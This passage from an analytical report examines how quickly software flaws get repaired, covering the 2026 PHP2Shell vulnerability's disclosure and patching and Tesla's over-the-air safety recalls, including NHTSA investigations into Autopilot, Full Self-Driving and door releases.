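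| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the danger |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official reference numbers circulate online, with no technical details |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake and deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21 October, 10:37 | CrowdSec's firewall blocks its first attempt |
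| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP releases the patches, a day early |

The foundation held back the patches when the news leaked on the 20th because the organisations that package PHP for different operating systems weren't ready. Publishing then would have shown attackers the flaw while many owners could not easily install the fix. One distributor, Chainguard, sent its customers the patches before the agreed time. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports don't withstand scrutiny. Amazon's record of 17 October gives Chainguard some support. Even so, shipping early protected Chainguard's customers at some risk to other companies' customers, since anyone who obtained the patches could study them.

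Security agencies told owners to patch critical PHP vulnerabilities at once or take their systems offline (Kelly, 2026, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*). Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. Six weeks later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Many operators spent the day of the release finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had installed.

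Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the next day. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, who had expected the attackers to move much faster. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful break-ins.

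SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that five days after the release, the only confirmed successful attacks were on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. Sophos also retracted a report of a successful attack. These reports might miss a skilled intruder who quietly took over a few servers, but there was no wave of break-ins like WannaCry's.

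It is unclear how much the patch protected servers. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks that giving large hosts the patch in advance probably protected many servers, and that the world was lucky the flaws were hard to exploit. That luck must have mattered a lot for most servers, because few had the patch. On 22 October the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a repaired version, according to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. That is an installation rate of about 2.4 per cent after one day. The true rate was probably higher, since some distributors repair an old version without changing its number. But PHP released patches for only four version series, and many servers run older ones, as Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days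 Before Patches*.

Owners who installed the October patches soon had to install more. On 19 November PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw had become public two days after the October release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*), but owners had no patch for it until almost four weeks later.

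### Attack times, installation times and AI

Attackers have become much faster since WannaCry. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that for flaws attackers had used, the average time between the patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, and about 8 per cent were still open after a year. The two samples differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a typical flaw on the list probably stayed open for weeks after attacks on it began.

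Some attacks in 2026 left owners little time to install a patch. The developers of WordPress, a program for running websites, issued a patch for a critical flaw on 17 July, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). WordPress had turned on forced automatic updates for the affected versions, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Automatic installation may be the only kind fast enough for such attacks. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, gave paying customers a rule against the attack on the day of the patch and scheduled the same rule for its free users 30 days later.

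AI has changed the pace mainly by making flaws easier to find. In 2024 PHP's developers suspected that a flaw in PHP was dangerous but could not show how an attacker would use it. In 2026 Calif's researchers, working with AI, showed how within two weeks of starting their audit, and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw on the same day. If two friendly teams can find a flaw at the same time, a hostile team with similar tools may soon find it too. The attempt on 17 October suggests that a hostile team had either found the flaw independently or stolen the details. Whittaker considers both possible.

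The people who write patches haven't sped up as much. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check and group reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. The October fix was released 71 days after Calif's report, with staff eventually working through weekends and around the clock. AI can also help attackers turn a published patch into an attack, although doing so for PHP2Shell took at least several days despite a great deal of effort. The US security firm Trail of Bits built an attack that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers, and kept it private.

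### Whether rivals make vendors patch faster

Vendors can control how soon they write a patch, and competition seems to speed them up. Several vendors often have the same flaw, for instance because their products share code. In a 2010 study, Arora and colleagues compared how long vendors took to patch flaws that affected different numbers of other vendors. They found that vendors patched faster when direct rivals shared the flaw, and also when the other affected vendors sold quite different products.

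The second result makes sense because a patch from any vendor can reveal the flaw to attackers, who may then turn to products that still have it. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), a preliminary workshop version, estimates that this threat brought patches forward by about 24 days. It estimates that competition for customers, who can compare vendors and punish the slow ones, brought patches forward by 52 days on average. Vendors with more sales were also faster, by about 2.5 days for each 10 per cent of extra sales, which fits the idea that a large seller spreads the cost of a patch over more copies. The data behind these estimates are now more than 20 years old.

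Both versions measure how fast vendors repair a flaw, but not how many flaws they ship, which rivalry can increase. Suppose a vendor without rivals releases a product with one flaw and patches it in 150 days. With rivals, it patches each flaw in 98 days, 52 days sooner, but launches early with two flaws. Its customers then face 196 days of exposure, counting each flaw separately, compared with 150 without rivals. In this example, competition leaves customers worse off if it raises the number of flaws by more than about half.

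Even the finding on speed may not hold everywhere. In *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, Jo (2024) studied web browsers, which are free to users and make money from advertising. An early version of the study, covering flaws from 2007 to 2016, found that browser makers patched faster when the market was more concentrated, although the benefit shrank when one maker became too dominant.

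PHP's foundation blames the two-year delay on a shortage of people and a poor way of making decisions. Competition for customers had little to do with it, since the developers give the language away. The delay ended once outsiders showed that the flaw could be exploited, because the team could no longer assume that attackers would fail to find it. That pressure resembles the threat that Arora and colleagues describe.

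## Tesla faults that a download repaired

Tesla has repaired several safety faults by over-the-air update within days of noticing them and before any injury it knew of, even though cars seem poor candidates for repair after release because their faults can kill. It designed its cars so that it could change nearly all their software remotely, and its customers install updates far more reliably than the owners of web servers do. US law requires carmakers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, so the public can see the dates and numbers.

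### A blank rear-camera screen

In April 2026 Tesla was sending customers a new software version, 2026.8.6, which had a fault in cars with an older onboard computer that Tesla stopped fitting in January 2024. If the driver started one of these cars and went straight into reverse, the rearview camera screen could stay blank for up to 11 seconds. A federal safety standard limits this delay because a driver who can't see behind the car may back over someone. The dates below come from Tesla's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026).

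| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 April | Engineers learn of the fault in one of Tesla's engineering cars and stop sending version 2026.8.6 |
| 11 April | Tesla begins sending a corrected version |
| 13–24 April | Engineers work out which customers' cars the fault could affect |
| 27 April | Tesla decides that the cars break the safety standard and that it must recall them |
| 4 May | Tesla files the recall of 218,868 cars, over 99.92 per cent of which already have the correction |
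| 3 July | Planned date for letters to owners |

At most about 175 cars still lacked the repair when Tesla filed the recall. The company knew of 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might relate to the fault, but no crashes. Drivers still had their mirrors and could look over their shoulders.

The repair was very fast, but an earlier update had caused the fault. Most of the affected cars were two to six years old, so they got the fault long after Tesla had sold them. A car whose maker could not change its software after sale would not have had this problem. Tesla has to make each new version work on several generations of computer, and its pre-release checks missed a failure on one of them. The filing gives no date for the first release of 2026.8.6, so it is unclear how long drivers had the fault before 10 April.

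### Longer stops, false braking and rolling stops

Tesla had shown years earlier that it could change even how a car brakes with a download. In May 2018 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, declined to recommend the Model 3 after measuring its stopping distance from 60 miles an hour at 152 feet, 7 feet longer than that of a Ford F-150 pickup. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, attributed the problem to the calibration of the braking system and promised a fix within days, according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 braking* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that the update began reaching cars on 25 May. In a new test the car stopped in 133 feet, and Consumer Reports recommended it.

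Musk described the update as an improvement for repeated heavy braking. Tesla had measured a stopping distance of 133 feet in its own tests, so those tests probably did not cover the conditions in which the car did worse. The brakes could stop the car in the shorter distance, and only the software had to change. Rivals helped speed up the repair, at least indirectly, because Consumer Reports had publicly compared the car with theirs and judged it worse.

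Tesla was slower to deliver automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. It had promised the feature as standard on Model S and Model X cars with its second generation of hardware, but Consumer Reports found that owners waited several months for the software. Tesla was plainly counting on a later update, and owners drove without the protection until it arrived.

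In October 2021 an update made some Teslas brake unnecessarily. Tesla sent it late on Saturday the 23rd to customers in the limited early-access programme for Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. When a car woke from a low-power mode, two of its chips could stop communicating. The car could then misjudge the speed of other vehicles, sound a false collision warning and brake. Customers began reporting this on Sunday morning.

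According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), within hours the company cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it, and on the rest it rolled back the software, switched off automatic emergency braking, or did both. By Sunday evening engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. In its first filing, dated that Friday, Tesla counted only 17 cars still without the correction. It finally counted 11,728 affected cars, 39 customer reports and no known crashes, and every car had the correction by 12 November.

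The 39 reports amount to about one for every 300 cars. If Tesla had first tried the version on 100 of its own cars for the same length of time, and its drivers had reported the fault at the same rate, it would have had little more than a one-in-four chance of hearing about the problem. This fits August and Niculescu's point about users as testers, since thousands of customers found in one night what a modest test fleet would probably have missed. But the people at greatest risk were in the cars behind, where a driver might not stop in time, and they had not joined any test programme. The temporary repair also left some owners without automatic emergency braking for a day or so.

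Tesla took much longer to remove a feature it had added on purpose. From 20 October 2020, drivers in the same early-access programme could choose a setting that let the car roll through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The software allowed this only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good and every road had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. NHTSA met Tesla about the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company decided on 20 January to disable it in 53,822 cars and expected to start sending the update in early February.

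Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the rolling stop. Disabling the feature was technically easy, but it stayed in cars for more than 15 months because Tesla did not consider it a fault. As with Facebook's sharing of friends' data, the software worked as its maker intended, so crash reports would not have revealed the problem. Exposure time depended on how soon a regulator objected.

### Six updates for Smart Summon

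Actually Smart Summon lets an owner standing nearby call the car across a car park with a phone app. NHTSA opened an investigation into it on 6 January 2025, covering about 2.6 million cars. The agency found 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, but no injuries. Cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards. The incidents usually happened early in a session, when the software had not detected the obstacle and the user had not seen it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the investigation, reports that incidents occurred in a fraction of 1 per cent of several million sessions.

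Tesla sent six updates while the investigation was open. The first two came on 15 January 2025, nine days after it began, and added better checks for blocked cameras, because two cars had driven into parked vehicles in snow. Two more that month improved the detection of snow and condensation. On 6 February Tesla improved the way cars react to moving gates, and on 20 November it added a second method of detecting objects.

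It is hard to tell how much the updates helped, because NHTSA gives no crash rates from before and after them. The agency closed the case on 3 April 2026, citing the low number and low severity of incidents, and added that closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist". Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reported that the agency had found the updates adequate, but NHTSA's document contains no such finding.

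The true number of incidents may be higher than 159. Tesla's own records supplied 142 of those, and people don't always report a scraped bumper. Electrek also notes that when the investigation opened, Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under a federal order that covers automated driving. Some of the damage was external harm because it fell on the owners of parked cars and gates, but it was nearly all minor and a body shop could repair it.

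### How many cars get the repair

Tesla's quarterly reports to NHTSA show that downloads reach recalled cars more reliably than workshop repairs do. The largest of these recalls covered 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of them as having the new software by the end of 2025, though this count does not show whether the repair worked. Completion rates are lower for recalls of faulty airbags, which workshops have to replace. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) lists 365 repaired cars out of 487 whose airbags could tear, and *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743* (2026) lists 147 out of 194 that had the wrong airbag.

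The airbag recalls are too small to be strong evidence. The smaller one covered 194 cars with the wrong airbag. Only 47 of them lacked the repair, and a few dozen wrecks, cars in storage or owners who had moved could account for most of those. With so few cars, the underlying repair rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 82 per cent. That range is still well below the rate for Autopilot, so chance is a smaller problem than the possibility that these cars differ from Tesla's other cars in age or ownership.

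Two larger recalls make a better comparison because in both the rear-camera image could fail to appear. One needed only a download, and its figures are in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V035* (2025). For the other, workshops had to check and repair a camera cable (NHTSA, *Recall Annual Report 21V00D*, 2026).

| Recall | Repair | Cars | First quarterly report | Fifth quarterly report | Latest report |
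|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Download | 2,031,220 | 89.7% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Rear camera, software | Download | 199,575 | 99.5% | 99.94% | 99.96% |
| Rear camera, cable | Workshop | 356,309 | 2.5% | 39.0% | 85.9% |
| Airbag that may tear | Workshop | 487 | 25.1% | 69.8% | 74.9% |
| Wrong airbag | Workshop | 194 | 38.7% | 64.4% | 75.8% |

By the first quarterly report, 971 cars still needed the camera download, while 347,325 still needed the cable repair. The cable recall eventually reached a fairly high share of cars, but that took about four years. A recall of 46,096 Cybertrucks for a trim panel that can fall off was similarly slow, with 46 per cent repaired by its third report (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 25V170*, 2026), compared with 97.6 per cent for the Autopilot recall at the same stage.

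Across the industry, completion rates are closer to those of Tesla's workshop recalls than to those of its downloads. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives 62.1 per cent for the major carmakers' recalls of 2018 to 2022, as of the fifth quarterly report. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives 65.8 per cent for vehicle recalls from 2012 to 2022, but about 87 per cent for cars up to three years old. Many of the Teslas in these recalls were fairly new, so 87 per cent is probably the better comparison. The completion rates for Tesla's downloads are still higher by about 11 percentage points or more.

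Downloads address the main reasons owners give for leaving a car unrepaired. About 40 per cent of those surveyed blamed inconvenience, which can mean a day off work or a long drive to a dealer. Carmakers also lose track of owners. In older recalls, up to 30 per cent of unrepaired cars change owner, or their owner changes address, every year. A download goes directly to the car, even when a recall letter might go to the wrong address.

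Owners may still need to act. Tesla's *Important Safety Recall*, its letter about the 2026 camera fault, asks anyone without the correction to tap an icon on the car's screen and accept the update, which takes less than five minutes to install. If the update keeps failing, Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* tells the owner to book a service appointment. In the Autopilot recall, 209,254 cars lacked the download at the first quarterly report, and 23,728 still lacked it at the end of 2025.

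All these figures come from Tesla's own counts, which NHTSA cannot verify. Tesla reported that no cars in any of the five recalls had been scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe of 356,309 cars over four years. NHTSA subtracts such cars when it calculates completion rates, so the true rates are probably a little higher for both downloads and workshop repairs. That wouldn't close the gap between the two in the early months, when it is widest.

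### The dispute over the word "recall"

Musk thinks "recall" is the wrong word for a download. In September 2022, when Tesla had to recall 1.1 million cars to correct their power windows, he called the terminology "outdated & inaccurate" and the repair "a tiny over-the-air software update". Hetzner (2022), in *Tesla’s recall that wasn’t*, agreed, arguing that the word normally means bringing a car to a mechanic. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk complained again in February 2023, calling the word "anachronistic and just flat wrong". The label may well lose Tesla some goodwill. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls* suggests that most people who read such news will imagine a million cars going back for a new part.

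The regulator had set out its position before Musk made either complaint. In September 2021 Tesla sent out an update to help Autopilot detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, without filing a recall. In a letter of 12 October, NHTSA (2021) told the company that any over-the-air update that reduces an unreasonable safety risk from a defect requires a recall notice. The company must file within five working days of when it knew or should have known of the defect. Two weeks after the letter, Tesla declared a recall over the false braking, though it was already sending out the correction. The letter may well have influenced that decision.

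A recall imposes duties beyond the repair. NHTSA acknowledged the 2026 camera recall in *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display/FMVSS 111* (2026), reminding Tesla that it had to write to owners and file eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones, and that no one may sell a vehicle that fails a federal safety standard. A slow recall can also bring a large penalty. Quartz (2026) reports that Ford was penalized $165 million for taking too long to recall cars with faulty rear cameras.

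Musk is right that the word "recall" can mislead, and NHTSA could choose another for repairs by download while keeping all of these duties. The duties matter more than the word, because without them Tesla could repair a fault quietly. Outsiders would not know how many cars were still affected, or how often updates themselves cause faults, as happened in October 2021 and April 2026. NHTSA classes recalls with over-the-air repairs as high risk and monitors them more closely, so it evidently thinks a fault still needs oversight after a download is released.

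### Why these repairs came in time

Drivers could see most of these faults the first time they happened. People report a blank screen, a car that brakes on an empty road or a car that hits a gate even when nobody is hurt. That kept the first part of exposure time short, and in most of these cases Tesla heard complaints before it heard of injuries. Drivers could see the rolling stop just as easily, but Tesla had no reason to treat sightings of it as complaints.

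The faults were also confined to software. The 2018 brakes, the 2021 chips and the 2026 cameras all worked properly once Tesla changed the code. When a worn cable caused the same blank screen, Tesla had to send letters and schedule appointments, and after five quarterly reports most of the cars were still unrepaired.

In its filings, Tesla doesn't give its commercial reasons for the timing of each release, so it's unclear from them whether pressure from rivals contributed to the faults. According to the filings, no serious injury was known when the repairs arrived, which was partly due to luck as well as speed. A driver following too closely could have died on the first night of the false braking, which Tesla began correcting about a day and a half after releasing the software that caused it.

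## Tesla hazards that updates did not settle

Nearly every car in Tesla's Autopilot recall has received the new software, but an updated car can still pose the danger that led to the recall. Software updates help less when drivers stop watching the road, when sun or fog blinds the car's cameras, or when passengers can't find the handle that opens a door without power.

### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

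Autopilot is safe only if the driver keeps supervising it. NHTSA opened an inquiry in August 2021 into eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles, and went on to review 956 crashes. It set aside 489, mostly because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that foreseeable misuse by drivers played an apparent part in at least 13 fatal crashes among the other 467, and that these crashes killed 14 people.

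Investigators found evidence of misuse in the cars' camera footage and data logs. They could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) found that it had been in view for at least five seconds in 59 of them. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers more than 500 feet in that time, enough for an attentive driver to stop. Most drivers braked in the last second or not at all, yet they had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. In March 2023 a Tesla on a North Carolina highway seriously injured a child getting off a school bus, a harm to a bystander that no later update could reverse.

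Tesla decided on the Autopilot recall on 5 December 2023, 28 months after the inquiry began, and was installing the new software in cars on the production line two days later. Nearly all the delay therefore came before Tesla agreed to act, so a faster download would hardly have shortened it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company agreed to the recall to resolve the matter, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

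The repair had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes along with some of their limits.

| Problem | Change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers switch off the steering without noticing | Optional setting that also switches off cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Owners of existing cars have to turn it on, and can turn it off again, even while driving |
| Drivers use Autopilot off highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Autopilot still works on those roads |
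| Drivers stop paying attention just after starting Autopilot | Closer monitoring in those moments | Tesla later altered its sensitivity |
| Drivers ignore warnings | One-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs | It applies only after repeated lapses |
| Drivers miss warnings on the screen | Larger text, placed higher | Model 3 and Model Y only |

None of these changes stops a driver from using Autopilot on a road with cross traffic or makes the car better at detecting a lorry in its path. They also don't change how the steering responds to the driver. When a driver nudged the wheel, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering, whereas the rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency thought that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. Tesla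 began to drop the name from one feature in 2026, when version 2026.8.6, the update that blanked some rear-camera screens, renamed "Navigate on Autopilot" as "Navigate on Autosteer". The change affects only names, according to the release notes reproduced in TeslaMagz's *2026.8.6 Software Update*.

By April 2024 NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the repair. It opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the repair was adequate.

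| Type of crash | Before the recall | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Tesla left a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off the steering without noticing | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of crash types was nearly the same as before. If the new setting had kept many drivers from switching off the steering without realizing it, crashes of that type should have made up a smaller share. But 20 crashes are too few to show much about the mix, and the proportions would also have stayed the same if the repair had reduced all three types equally.

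The 20 crashes after the repair do not prove that it failed. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types in the year or so to August 2023, about 17 a month. The 20 later crashes happened over about four and a half months, or four to five a month. That looks like a big improvement, but the later count was preliminary and covered only cars with the repair, some of which had received it well after December. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries in the 20 crashes.

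A fair comparison requires the number of miles driven with Autopilot on, both with and without the repair. NHTSA asked Tesla for these figures by week. Tesla responded on 1 July 2024 but requested confidentiality for the whole response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), so there is no public version.

NHTSA's own test gives a more direct reason for doubt. With the driver-facing camera covered, its engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall, one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and the other to reduce collisions in high-speed turn lanes.

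The latest public step in RQ24009 seems to be from August 2024, when NHTSA (2024) granted Tesla an extension until 4 September to submit some attachments. The agency does not appear to have published a decision since, so the inquiry seems to still be open more than two and a half years after it began.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy" (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*). Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that people given little to do will stop concentrating even with their eyes on the road, and that no monitoring technology can force them to pay attention. If she is right, limiting where Autopilot works would help more than another warning. Tesla could also make that change by download, but it would take away something its customers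 use.

Tesla's cars in China have already needed a second round of updates. Tesla recalled 1.6 million cars there in early 2024 to discourage misuse of its driver assistance, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla is recalling another 1.6 million vehicles in China*. In August 2026 it recalled 2.74 million Chinese-built cars to add in-cabin driver monitoring, according to Hilotin's *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*. The second recall is so large that it must include many cars from the first.

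### Full Self-Driving in glare and fog

Full Self-Driving handles more of the driving than Autopilot, including turns and traffic lights. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It also sent existing cars a software update to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough and warn the driver. The dates below come from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

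| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins the move to cameras alone |
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using Full Self-Driving is in a fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins work on an update to the detection software |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the inquiry to an engineering analysis |

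Tesla started on the update 213 days after the crash, but only one day after reporting it. The timing suggests that the report prompted the work, although NHTSA does not give Tesla's reasons or state when the company first learned of the crash. Tesla could send software to millions of cars, but this did not help during those seven months because the company had not begun to write the repair.

Drivers noticed the false braking of October 2021 at once, but a car that can't detect objects through glare may drive normally until something is in front of it. Drivers can see the glare, but they can't tell whether it is impairing the software. The car is supposed to warn them, but in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the warning came immediately before the impact or not at all. In those crashes, the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

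NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla estimates that the update might have affected only three of them if the cars had had it, and it would not necessarily have prevented those three. In April 2025 Tesla told investors that it had a way of processing camera signals that eliminated the problem with glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also wrote, in the notice opening the engineering analysis, that it doubts the updated software gives adequate warnings. It is examining six more incidents.

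The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and crash labelling kept it from finding them all consistently. A car can report a crash automatically only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Tesla mostly receives these reports when airbags or similar devices go off, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes that American police record. If Full Self-Driving crashes follow the same pattern, Tesla would automatically receive reports of about the same share.

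Some of Tesla's crash reports also reached the regulator late. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of the delays, which Tesla blamed on a fault in its data collection. The company said it had fixed the fault.

Even with perfect reporting, it would take time to learn whether the update worked, because a fall from nine crashes to six over the same number of miles could easily be chance. A company can see almost immediately whether an update has fixed a blank screen, but when crashes are rare, it may have to wait for many more before it can tell whether an update has reduced them. Testing the cars on a track in artificial fog would give an answer sooner and put fewer people at risk.

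In September, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* on Teslas that had been standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons from the public records. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described further cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, again with redactions. These reports don't establish that the software caused the crashes, but the redactions make it hard for anyone outside Tesla and the regulator to check.

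### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws. By 3 December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from carmakers and four media reports that might be relevant, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). These described cars running red lights, entering oncoming lanes and going straight from turning lanes.

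Drivers can see these faults, so slow detection is less of an obstacle than with glare. But a supervising driver may have only a moment to respond. If a car waiting at a red light suddenly moves off, the driver has to notice, work out that the car is wrong and brake before it reaches the crossing traffic. NHTSA is therefore asking whether the car obeys the signal and what it shows the driver before it acts. It is also asking about every update that Tesla has made or plans to make in response.

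NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 9 March 2026 to supply the video and data files for these incidents. Both Full Self-Driving inquiries were open in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The visibility inquiry covered 3.2 million cars and had reached the final stage, engineering analysis. The traffic inquiry covered 2.9 million and was at an earlier stage. NHTSA usually decides whether there should be a recall within a year of starting an engineering analysis (Fortune, 2022). That would mean a decision on the visibility inquiry by about March 2027, and none appears to have come yet.

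NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a related petition about some 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, which operate without a supervising driver. The evidence is thin, because the petitioner supplied links to only three videos and alleged no crashes. But if the allegation is true, the cars have no driver to slow them down while Tesla writes a correction.

### Door releases in China

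Many Teslas have doors that open electrically. If a crash cuts the power, the people inside must use a mechanical release. China's market regulator found that the release may be hard to spot because its colour is close to that of the surrounding trim. On 21 August 2026 Tesla announced a recall of 2,975,910 cars in China. The Chinese-built cars among them were made from March 2019 to April 2026, according to Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026).

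Tesla will stick labels beside the door releases and send an update that lowers the windows automatically after a crash. Electrek's *Tesla recalls nearly 3 million cars in China over door escape risk* points out that Tesla will not change the door mechanism. An open window gives people another way out and lets a rescuer reach in. But the windows are electric too, so the update presumably works only if the car still has power just after the impact. The labels work without power, but a passenger must be conscious and able to read them, perhaps in the dark or in smoke.

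Michael Brooks, director of the American advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, says the repair leaves the main problem in place. In an emergency people reach for the handle they normally use, and in these cars the mechanical release is somewhere else. He would put the electrical and mechanical releases in the same handle, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls 3 Million EVs in China Over Door Handle Safety*. The same article cites a Bloomberg investigation that found at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents in which people could not open the doors of a burning Tesla. Not all of the incidents were in China, and some of the victims might have died anyway, but in several cases people had survived the impact.

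Tesla has not publicly explained why it chose labels and software. The most likely reason is cost. Assuming, purely for illustration, that a new mechanism cost $100 a door, fitting four to every car would cost about $1.2 billion. Sam Fiorani of the research firm AutoForecast Solutions expects the actual repair to be cheap, according to The National's *Tesla begins record vehicle recall in China over hidden door handles*.

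It is also reasonable to start with a software update. Workshop repairs take years to reach most cars, as Tesla's camera-cable recall showed, while an update that opens the windows can reach nearly every car within weeks. This supports sending the update first, but not relying on it alone. Even this repair isn't entirely software, because someone has to attach the labels by hand.

Regulators have so far asked for further changes only in future cars. China's new rules on door handles apply to newly approved models from 2027, according to Ars Technica's *Chinese regulators tell Tesla to fix nearly 3 million cars* (2026). In July 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition to declare the door releases defective but began work on a new safety standard. At the time of the Chinese recall, no carmaker had told NHTSA of plans for a similar recall in the United States.

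### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's main defence of its driver assistance is that people crash less often with it. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 993,000 miles without it for the third quarter of 2025. Taken at face value, these figures mean that driving with Autopilot is more than six times as safe. If that were true, strict limits on Autopilot could cause more deaths than they prevented.

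NHTSA points out that Tesla typically counts only crashes in which airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices go off. Most crashes that police record are too mild to set these off. Leaving them out makes both figures look better, so it may not distort the comparison much.

The choice of roads probably matters more. Tesla designed Autosteer mainly for highways without junctions, which have fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving. Suppose every car, with or without Autopilot, crashes once per 5 million miles on highways and once per million miles on other roads, and that 90 per cent of Autopilot miles are on highways but only 10 per cent of other miles are. Tesla would then report one crash per 3.6 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.1 million without it. Autopilot would appear more than three times as safe even though it had prevented no crashes.

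A proper comparison would match the type of road, the weather, the age of the car and the driver. Even then, it would show only whether Autopilot is safer than no Autopilot. NHTSA was asking whether Autopilot with weak checks on driver attention was acceptable when Tesla could have built stronger ones. A system can reduce total crashes and still allow deaths that a better design would have prevented.

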